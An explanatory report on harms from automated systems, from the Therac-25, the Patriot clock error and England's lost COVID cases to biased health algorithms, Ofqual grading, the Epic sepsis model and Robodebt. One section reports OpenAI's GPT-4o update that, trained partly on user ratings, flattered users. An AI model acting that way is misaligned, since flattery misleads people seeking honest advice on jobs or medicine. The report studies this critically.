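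Each hospital saw one or two strange injuries and had little reason to suspect a pattern. Only the manufacturer could connect them, much as Irregular could connect its customers' hacking incidents. The manufacturer repeatedly told hospitals that the Therac-25 could not have given an overdose. In early 1987, American and Canadian regulators called for hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and the manufacturer then added hardware protection.

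The manufacturer had a legitimate aim and presumably believed in its machine, but its responses to the hospitals make it hard to believe it was willing to investigate. A summary of the article blames software errors and the manufacturer's failure to follow proper software practice, which amounts to negligence. But Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so little is known about how the company developed and checked the software. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

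### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25 accidents as unusual because they involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as failing to plan for a situation. The 1991 failure of a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia involved both an unplanned situation and an arithmetic error.

The US Army designed the Patriot missile system to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, where crews would move it every few hours to avoid detection. During the Gulf War, crews used it to defend fixed sites against Iraqi Scud missiles and left it running for days. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains why running it for so long mattered.

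The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which means multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one-third never ends in decimal:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. If 23 of the bits are available for the fraction, the error works out as follows:

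- The stored value is 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, which falls short of 0.1 by about 0.0000000954 seconds.
- In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- The total error is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds.

This agrees with GAO's figure of 0.3433 seconds. A Scud moves fast enough for an error of a third of a second to matter. After the radar first detected a missile, the computer calculated a "range gate", the area of sky in which to look for it next. The clock error moved this area away from the missile.

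| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as approximately 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,680 metres a second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The discrepancy does not affect the outcome, because the system lost its target once the range gate had shifted by half, after about 20 hours.

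On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Another 97 people were wounded, and the battery fired no missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

The Army had known about the problem since at least 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, 2.5% an hour, the system would fail after 20 hours. But officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for as long as the Israelis did, and nobody worked out the limit. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not specify a number of hours.

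The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack. Even without it, the crew could have prevented the shift by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. American commanders had also made the problem harder to find by not using their portable data recorders, which they feared might shut the system down. The Israelis noticed the shift because they used theirs.

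A correct clock might not have saved the 28 people. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the Army project manager's claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of Scuds. The clock error took away the battery's chance of stopping the missile, but nobody knows how good that chance was.

### The spreadsheet that lost 15,841 cases

In autumn 2020 England's contact tracers phoned people who had tested positive for COVID-19, asked whom they had met and told those contacts to stay at home. Public Health England, the agency that passed positive results to the tracers, used an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. When a file was full, the remaining cases were left out. Between 25 September and 2 October the tracers did not receive 15,841 cases, 15–20% of the total. Staff found the problem on the night of 2 October and sent the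 missing cases on. By then an estimated 48,000 contacts had not been traced in time.

The people who had tested positive still received their results, so they had no reason to complain, and their contacts didn't know that anyone should have called them. Because every case in England went through one system, a single full file could affect the whole country, but one correction could also restore the missing cases.

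To estimate how many people this harmed, Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, treated the error as a natural experiment, because it hit some areas much harder than others, apparently by chance. The agency did not publish the missing cases by area, so Fetzer and Graeber calculated them. For each of 315 districts, they took the final number of positive tests from 20–27 September and subtracted the number that had been reported by 2 October. This gave them 7,242 late cases, fewer than half of the official total, but the ones with the most time to spread the disease.

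Fetzer and Graeber then used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in infections in badly affected districts with the change in less affected ones so that fixed differences between districts cancel out. The main risk is that the badly affected districts were already heading for a worse outbreak. To guard against that, the researchers allowed districts with different levels of infection before the error to follow different trends, and they matched pairs of districts in which the epidemic had developed similarly.

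Their main estimate was 0.6 extra infections a day for each late case, or about 25 over six weeks. Multiplying this by 7,242 gives about 184,000 infections. Their analyses give a range of 126,836 to 185,188 extra infections and 1,521 to 2,049 extra deaths, although one of their main calculations gives 2,433 deaths, above that range. They caution against taking the size of these estimates at face value, because infections spread between districts and do not grow linearly. Fetzer and Graeber (2021) later reported, in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, that properly traced cases were associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths than cases that tracers initially missed.

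*Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a review by Johns Hopkins University, praises the design but doubts the size of the effect. It points out that each late case had only about three contacts outside the home, so for each one to lead to 25 extra infections, an implausible number of those contacts would have had to catch the virus, and tracing would have had to be implausibly good at preventing those infections.

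In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) followed the affected people instead of their districts. They compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 others from about the same days. Tracing took an average of six days for the delayed cases and three for the others. They then looked at each case's contacts and at what they call secondary contacts, the contacts of those contacts who became infected.

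The delay seemed to spread the virus slightly more outside the home. Among secondary contacts from other households, 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. But most contacts lived with the infected person, and their infection rate was no higher with the delay. Overall infection rates were about the same in both groups, and so were hospital admissions, at 3.4% and 3.2% of secondary contacts. Deaths were too rare to compare reliably.

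The differences that Findlater and colleagues found, applied to the numbers of contacts outside the home, come to about 90 extra infections, compared with more than 125,000 in Fetzer and Graeber's study. Findlater and colleagues' records leave out contacts whom people forgot or concealed, and they follow the virus for only two steps, whereas Fetzer and Graeber could in principle capture everyone over six weeks. These omissions seem unlikely to explain such a large difference.

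Some of Findlater's colleagues worked for the UK Health Security Agency, the successor to the agency that lost the cases, so their study needs careful reading. But I find their result more convincing because they had the actual list of affected people, which Fetzer and Graeber had to infer. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, included one natural experiment on the failure. It rated the study as high quality and its result as "not suggestive" of an effect. The lost rows certainly delayed thousands of warnings, but the claim that they caused more than 1,500 deaths is doubtful.

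### Computerised drug orders

Handwritten prescriptions can be illegible, and a busy doctor can easily write the wrong dose. Computerised physician order entry, in which doctors enter orders into a computer, should prevent many such mistakes. The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial version to reduce errors and deaths. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether it had done so.

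The study covered children whom other hospitals had transferred to Pittsburgh for specialist care. Their death rate rose from 2.80% in the 13 months before the change to 6.57% in the five months after it.

The hospital had installed the system in only six days, and the researchers suggested that it slowed treatment, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Before the change, staff could prepare orders for a critically ill child who was still on the way. Afterwards they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order also took longer than writing one, and nurses spent time at the computer that they would otherwise have spent at the bedside. The system delayed both routine prescriptions, for which a few minutes rarely matter, and orders for children who arrived in shock, for whom a few minutes can be fatal.

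A children's hospital in Seattle installed the same commercial system and found no rise in deaths in its intensive care unit. A later study at Stanford's children's hospital found that deaths fell after the hospital introduced computerised ordering. These results would be hard to explain if the software itself had been deadly.

Before its system went live, the Seattle hospital had prepared sets of intensive care orders, so a doctor could order a standard group of treatments at once. The Pittsburgh hospital did not have these sets when its system went live, and doctors had to enter orders one by one. Seattle could also learn from Pittsburgh's experience. *Lessons from "Unexpected Increased Mortality"* (Sittig, Ash and Zhang, 2006) drew on the Pittsburgh study to advise other hospitals on how to introduce such systems.

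All three studies compared one hospital before and after a change, so they cannot separate the effect of the ordering system from that of everything else that changed at the same time. The fall at Stanford therefore does not prove that computerised ordering saves lives. The Pittsburgh figures are especially uncertain because five months do not cover every season, and the rates of 2.80% and 6.57% do not adjust for how ill the children were. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but it would be rash to say that the system more than doubled the risk of death.

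### How far the comparison goes

| Case | Good aim | Small error | What multiplied it | Delay | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front sleeping | Stop babies choking | Untested reasoning about vomit | Popular books that repeated each other's arguments | 21 years from the second study to the British campaign | Campaigns for back sleeping |
| Therac-25 | Treat cancer | Software that missed a quick correction, without hardware interlocks | The same software in 11 machines | 19 months from the first known overdose to the last | Pressure from regulators and new hardware protection |
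| Patriot | Stop missiles | A value of 0.1 cut short | 100 hours of continuous running | 14 days from the Israeli data to the attack | Corrected software, one day late |
| COVID-19 spreadsheet | Warn contacts | A limit of 65,536 rows | One system for the whole country | 8 days | Staff found the missing cases and sent them on |
| Drug ordering in Pittsburgh | Prevent medical errors | Extra steps before treatment | Use of the system for urgent and routine orders alike | At least 5 months | No clear end, though other hospitals prepared better |

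Most of these technologies did not judge individual people. Spock gave every family the same advice, and the spreadsheet lost any cases past its last available row. The Therac-25 and the ordering system carried out decisions that doctors had already made about their patients. The Patriot made judgments about objects in the sky. Nobody in these five cases had to prove their innocence, whereas an automated decision system can label a particular person ineligible or dishonest, and that label can spread to other records about them.

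This difference might also make errors in automated decision systems easier to detect. A claimant who loses a benefit usually knows it and has a reason to complain, while parents who lost a baby to SIDS could not have known that the advice was to blame. But a complaint shortens the delay only if someone investigates it, and the Therac-25's manufacturer had reports of injured patients from several hospitals.

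The five cases are also a biased sample, because people remember disasters. They show that repetition can magnify a small error, but not how often it does. Repetition spreads good advice just as well. For example, parents learned to put babies to sleep on their backs largely from the same kinds of books and leaflets that had once recommended putting them on their fronts.

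## How do mistakes get into systems designed to help?

The builders of an automated decision system must choose what it will predict or reward, and that choice can do harm even if every later step goes well. An American company predicted patients' costs when hospitals needed to know how ill they were. The designers of Britain's liver allocation scheme counted only five years of survival. England's exam regulator fitted pupils' grades to their schools' past results. OpenAI trained a chatbot partly on users' ratings, and its answers became flattering. The Epic Sepsis Model also had a poorly chosen target, but hospitals could have found that out by testing the model on their own patients.

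### Predicting costs instead of illness

Large American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Places are limited, so many hospitals use a commercial algorithm to choose patients. One such algorithm gives each patient a risk score. According to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, it automatically identifies patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and doctors help decide on those from the 55th to the 96th.

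The score predicts the patient's medical costs. This was a reasonable approach because sick people generally cost more, insurers already record costs, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The developers also left race out of the algorithm's data.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score, using 2013–15 data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* names Optum as the seller of the algorithm.

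The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they had less access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist four times a year and costs $9,000. The other can't get time off work, so they go twice and cost $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person as less in need of help.

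To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM, an American health-care research foundation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, Black patients' share of automatic enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is a benchmark that no working algorithm had achieved, and it relies on the number of chronic conditions as a measure of need.

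The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and changed only the label, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This was a large improvement, but still well short of the benchmark.

PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that retraining the algorithm to take patients' health into account reduced the bias by 84%. Under the original algorithm, Black patients had nearly 50,000 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Retraining reduced that difference to fewer than 8,000.

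After publishing the study, the researchers offered free help to other organisations wanting to remove bias from their algorithms. The US Veterans Health Administration has worked to remove bias from its own clinical tools, as List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023) describe in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. Neither effort shows whether every hospital that used the cost-based algorithm has replaced it. The size of the bias elsewhere is also uncertain. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that the original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

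### Counting only five years of survival

When someone in the UK donates a liver after death, NHS Blood and Transplant decides which patient to offer it to. Until 2018, it offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the patient with the greatest need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the replacement system, which matches livers to patients nationally. The agency expected the change to add life-years and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

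The scheme uses two statistical models, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list and the other how long the same patient will survive after a transplant. For most patients, the difference between the two predictions is the transplant benefit score:

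score = predicted survival over five years with this liver − predicted survival over five years without a transplant

The agency ranks compatible patients by this score and offers the liver to the one at the top. Both predictions stop at five years, so the score does not include any life that a transplant adds after that.

Imagine two patients, aged 66 and 31, waiting for the same liver. The older one is closer to death, while the younger one could live for decades with a new liver. The table gives the average number of years each would live within different periods.

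| Period counted | Patient aged 66: with transplant − without = gain | Patient aged 31: with transplant − without = gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 years | 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 | 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0 |
| First 15 years | 9.0 − 1.0 = 8.0 | 13.0 − 3.0 = 10.0 |
| Whole life | 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 | 33.0 − 3.0 = 30.0 |

With the five-year cap, the older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain three times as many years from it. Most recipients live through most of the first five years after a transplant, so the cap makes patients' prospects look similar. The ranking then depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant.

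Critics of the scheme found that its models predicted more benefit for older patients, including some too well to qualify for the UK waiting list, than for many younger patients with urgent disease. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, quotes their analysis. The groups object both to the cap and to the weight that the models give to age. Raising the cap alone would not correct a model that misjudged how age affects survival on the waiting list.

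The dispute also reached the *Lancet*, where Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, published a reply defending their criticism.

NHS Blood and Transplant argues that the scheme directs each liver to the patient most likely to benefit and should save lives on the waiting list. The results partly support this. After the change, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates evened out across age groups, while livers shifted from younger patients to older ones. Someone who thinks patients of all ages should have the same chance of surviving the wait could call that a success. But the scheme was also supposed to add life-years, which a five-year score measures poorly.

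The cap may have been sensible in 2018, because long-term predictions need long-term data. Removing it would put many older patients near the back of the queue, because the score would then be based on remaining lifetime. By choosing a time limit, the designers answered, perhaps without meaning to, the moral question of how to weigh a few years for one person against decades for another.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 but kept the five-year definition. That cap was still in place in September 2025, when the patient groups asked the agency, as part of its review of the scheme, to give more weight to life-years beyond five years.

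### Grading pupils by their school's past

On 18 March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19. These included GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which decide most university places. *Consultation decisions* reports that the government promised pupils would not be unfairly penalised. Ofqual, the exam regulator, set out to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, according to the executive summary of its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*.

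Schools sent in a grade for each pupil and a ranking of all the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected many of the teachers' grades to be generous and wanted a grade to mean the same at every school and in every year. It therefore standardised the grades with what it called the direct centre-level performance approach, a "centre" being a school or college. For A levels it worked roughly like this:

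1. Ofqual took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs than earlier pupils.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It set national grade boundaries that kept overall results close to those of earlier years.

The adjustment in the second step follows a simple formula. For each grade, the share of pupils who should get it is

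P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade. For this year's pupils, q is the share predicted to get it, based on their GCSE results and national data, and p is the same prediction for earlier pupils. Finally, r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could find.

Suppose a chemistry class has 20 pupils and Ofqual has everyone's GCSE results, so r is 1. In the past, 20% of the school's chemists got an A. GCSE results predict 30% As for this year's class and 25% for earlier ones, so this year's predicted share of As is 20 + (30 − 25), or 25%.

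| Grade | Past share | Adjustment | New share | Pupils |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A* | 5% | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| A | 20% | +5 | 25% | 5 |
| B | 35% | 0 | 35% | 7 |
| C | 25% | −5 | 20% | 4 |
| D or E | 10% | 0 | 10% | 2 |
| Fail | 5% | 0 | 5% | 1 |

Before the national boundaries are set, the pupil ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected a C and nobody in this year's class would have failed the exam. The pupil ranked second gets an A, however good they are, because the school's record allows for only one A*. A model like this can predict a class's overall results quite well and still be wrong about many of the pupils.

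Small classes needed different treatment because three years of results from a handful of pupils are a poor guide to how the next few will do. If a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. Between about five and 15 entries, it combined the teachers' grades with the model's, and above that it relied on the model.

Using teachers' grades for small classes was statistically sensible, but those grades were higher on average, so it helped pupils in small classes, which are more common at private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

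Before results day, someone warned the government in an email that pupils would be judged on their schools' records instead of their own merit and that improving schools would suffer. *Schools Week* published the email among documents released under freedom of information law (Dickens, 2021).

When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Most had gone down by one grade, but about 3.5% had gone down by two or more. After protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August. Pupils then received their teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

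The withdrawal caused average grades to jump and put pupils whose teachers had graded strictly at a disadvantage to those whose teachers had been generous. Ofqual had been right that it needed a way to make teachers' grades comparable. But with the exams gone, it had very little recent evidence about how any one pupil compared with pupils at other schools, and a more elaborate model could not have supplied it.

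### Rewarding flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model's answers sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People ask ChatGPT whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, though it is not quite an automated decision system, since nobody makes official decisions based on its answers.

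OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective but paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and more damaging to the company.

To train a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI has it write responses to prompts and scores them using several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

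An invented example shows how a small change in weights can do this. A user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer would score 8 for quality and 5 for user ratings, while a flattering one would score 6 and 9. If ratings have weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one's is 6 + 3*w*. The honest answer scores higher when *w* is below one-third. Above that, training favours flattery, even if quality still has most of the weight.

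OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on small groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. But those tests partly measured success by thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy.

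The human testers came closer to finding the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI went with a set of favourable measurements over these vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem quickly, but at this scale even a few days of bad advice can reach a great many people.

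These are OpenAI's own accounts, so they are better evidence of what the company did than of why it did it. OpenAI says it will now treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### Trusting the developer's test

Hospitals that buy a predictive model usually see the developer's accuracy figures first, and many never produce their own. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems. Epic sold its sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals and reported that it scored 0.76 to 0.83 at ranking patients by risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. In this outside test, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

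In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the lower accuracy. Epic, the tool's developer, identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or a lab test. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it.

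A warning helps most when the doctor hasn't yet noticed anything. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and left out scores the model produced after a clinician had stepped in. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. It flagged nearly one in five of all patients, and only 12% of those had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Both figures could therefore be correct, but only one measured what a hospital needed to know. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a later study in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

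Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a better definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it with their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

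The sepsis model still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At the hospital with the best score, 0.92, four out of five flags were wrong because under 2% of the patients counted there had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many cases or overwhelmed its staff with alerts.

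The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet. The researchers left them out on Epic's recommendation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, although an alert could hardly have given doctors much notice of sepsis that began so early.

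The choice of sepsis definition also still matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores. The same predictions scored 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the result fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactic acid test, a common step when sepsis is suspected.

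An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the current model's local adjustment addresses the differences between sites, and the four-system study partly supports this. But according to Epic, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

### Can better targets repair these systems?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that failures like these come from a flawed general approach, which they call "predictive optimisation". This means using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. One example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Wang and colleagues test developers' claims that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient.

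Two members of the team describe the method in *AI cannot predict the future*. They went through 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of data science competitions, found 47 real applications and picked the eight most consequential. From more than 100 papers they drew seven criticisms, and then checked each one against the eight applications:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with the school dropout models.
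- The quantity in the data may differ from the one that matters, as cost differs from illness.
- The people a system judges may differ from those in its training data.
- Nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning.
- Technical adjustments alone can't remove differences in performance between groups.
- People often have no effective way to contest a decision.
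- People change their behaviour once they know what the system measures.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation fails by its own standards, and that any application of it should count as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws they identify.

Developers can fix many of the flaws. Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the bias they found by changing what the algorithm predicted, and Epic's second version improved on its first after the company changed the definition of sepsis and let hospitals adjust the model. Some researchers also argue that biased algorithms are easier to correct than biased people. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers a way to look for such flaws early. It uses validity theory, the study of whether a test measures what it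 is supposed to measure, to develop questions about a system's target and data that developers should answer when deciding whether to build it.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Wang and colleagues leave room for a system whose developer can justify it, and good answers to Coston and Kawakami's questions would be part of that justification. They disagree mainly about how often a developer could succeed. Both repairs above came after hospitals had used the faulty versions on large numbers of patients and outsiders had documented the faults. The repairs show that such systems can be fixed, but they give less reason to expect developers to fix them unprompted.

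Some of the seven criticisms are harder to answer than others. Changing what the care-management algorithm predicted removed most of its measured bias, but a patient's illness is only a proxy for how much the programme would help them. To measure that benefit, a hospital would need to compare similar patients with and without the extra care, ideally by assigning some places at random.

Ofqual had no comparable fix, because the evidence that would have distinguished one pupil from another did not exist. It could only choose among rough methods or postpone the decision until pupils had sat an exam. A transplant service with one liver and several dying patients can't postpone. It has to rank them, and any ranking that accounts for survival relies on a prediction by a doctor or a model.

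## How did checks on benefit claimants hit so many innocent people?

A benefits agency can usually find out what it needs to know, whereas a transplant service has to rely on predictions. Pay slips, for example, will normally show whether someone earned too much in March. Yet agencies in Australia, Britain, Michigan and the Netherlands stopped payments to many thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, or demanded money back from them. The agencies started with a sign of a possible problem, such as two sets of figures that didn't match, and then left it to the claimant to show that there wasn't one.

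### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists its several official names. The scheme's stated aim was to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

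Australian claimants report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only totals from employers, often for a whole year. The department used a method called income averaging, which divided each total equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, and compared the result with what the claimant had reported.

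Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$13,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims unemployment benefit from January to June and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 in the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
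| --- | --- | --- |
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Was she claiming benefit? | No | Yes |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. On earnings of A$500, her benefit would fall by A$200 a fortnight, so the department concludes that she owes A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. A 10% penalty for failing to report her income brings the bill to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

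Averaging got her annual income right but moved A$6,500 of it from the months when she claimed nothing to the months when she was living on benefit. For people who claimed only while they were out of work, this kind of error could only count against them, so the errors could not cancel out over many cases. Students were also vulnerable because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

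Deanna Amato was one such student. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that she worked for a café in 2011–12 and became eligible for a student benefit on 21 March 2012. The café had reported her earnings for the whole year, A$24,811, which averages about A$950 a fortnight. In 2017 the department wrote to her at an address she had left three years earlier. An officer left her a phone message on 27 February 2018 and another the next morning. Fifty-three minutes after the second message, an officer decided to apply the averaged figure. The department later took money from her tax refund.

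Amato had reported her fortnightly income in 2012, and the department still had those reports. It instructed officers not to use such reports unless the claimant could verify them in conversation. As a result, an estimate that ignored when she had worked took precedence over the income she had reported at the time.

### What the department took out

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as the start of an investigation. Each year officers selected about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer what it had paid and when.

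Under Robodebt the department stopped asking employers. It sent claimants the tax office's figure and told them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove otherwise, it averaged the figure and raised a debt. Lawyers would call this a reversed burden of proof, because the claimant had to disprove the system's finding instead of the department having to prove it. The department wanted as little human involvement as possible because most of the predicted savings depended on it. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to go online.

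Many people had no way to prove what they had earned. The checks went back about five years, but the department's website had told claimants to keep their pay slips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses, as Amato's did. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it had good reason to expect that most of its debts would come from averaging.

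Even people who answered honestly could end up with a debt. The letter asked the claimant to confirm an employer's name and a sum of money. The warehouse worker would have recognised "A$13,000" as her earnings for the year and clicked to confirm. Nobody warned her that the department would spread the money over the whole year. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

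The Royal Commission found another mistake in the savings forecast. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments for the first three years it examined, and it assumed that hundreds of thousands of these mismatches were debts. But a mismatch doesn't always mean an overpayment, and officers had already worked through the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. Overpayments were less common in the remaining files, so a larger share of the flags was likely to be wrong.

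The department made matters worse by rushing. The last part of the limited release in 2016 involved around 1,000 people. The department then went straight to sending 20,000 letters a week, which meant contacting as many people each week as its officers used to investigate in a year. It had not properly evaluated the pilot, and it had put off testing the screens with users until 2017. The software sometimes counted the same job twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. Better software would have prevented this double counting, but not the warehouse worker's bill.

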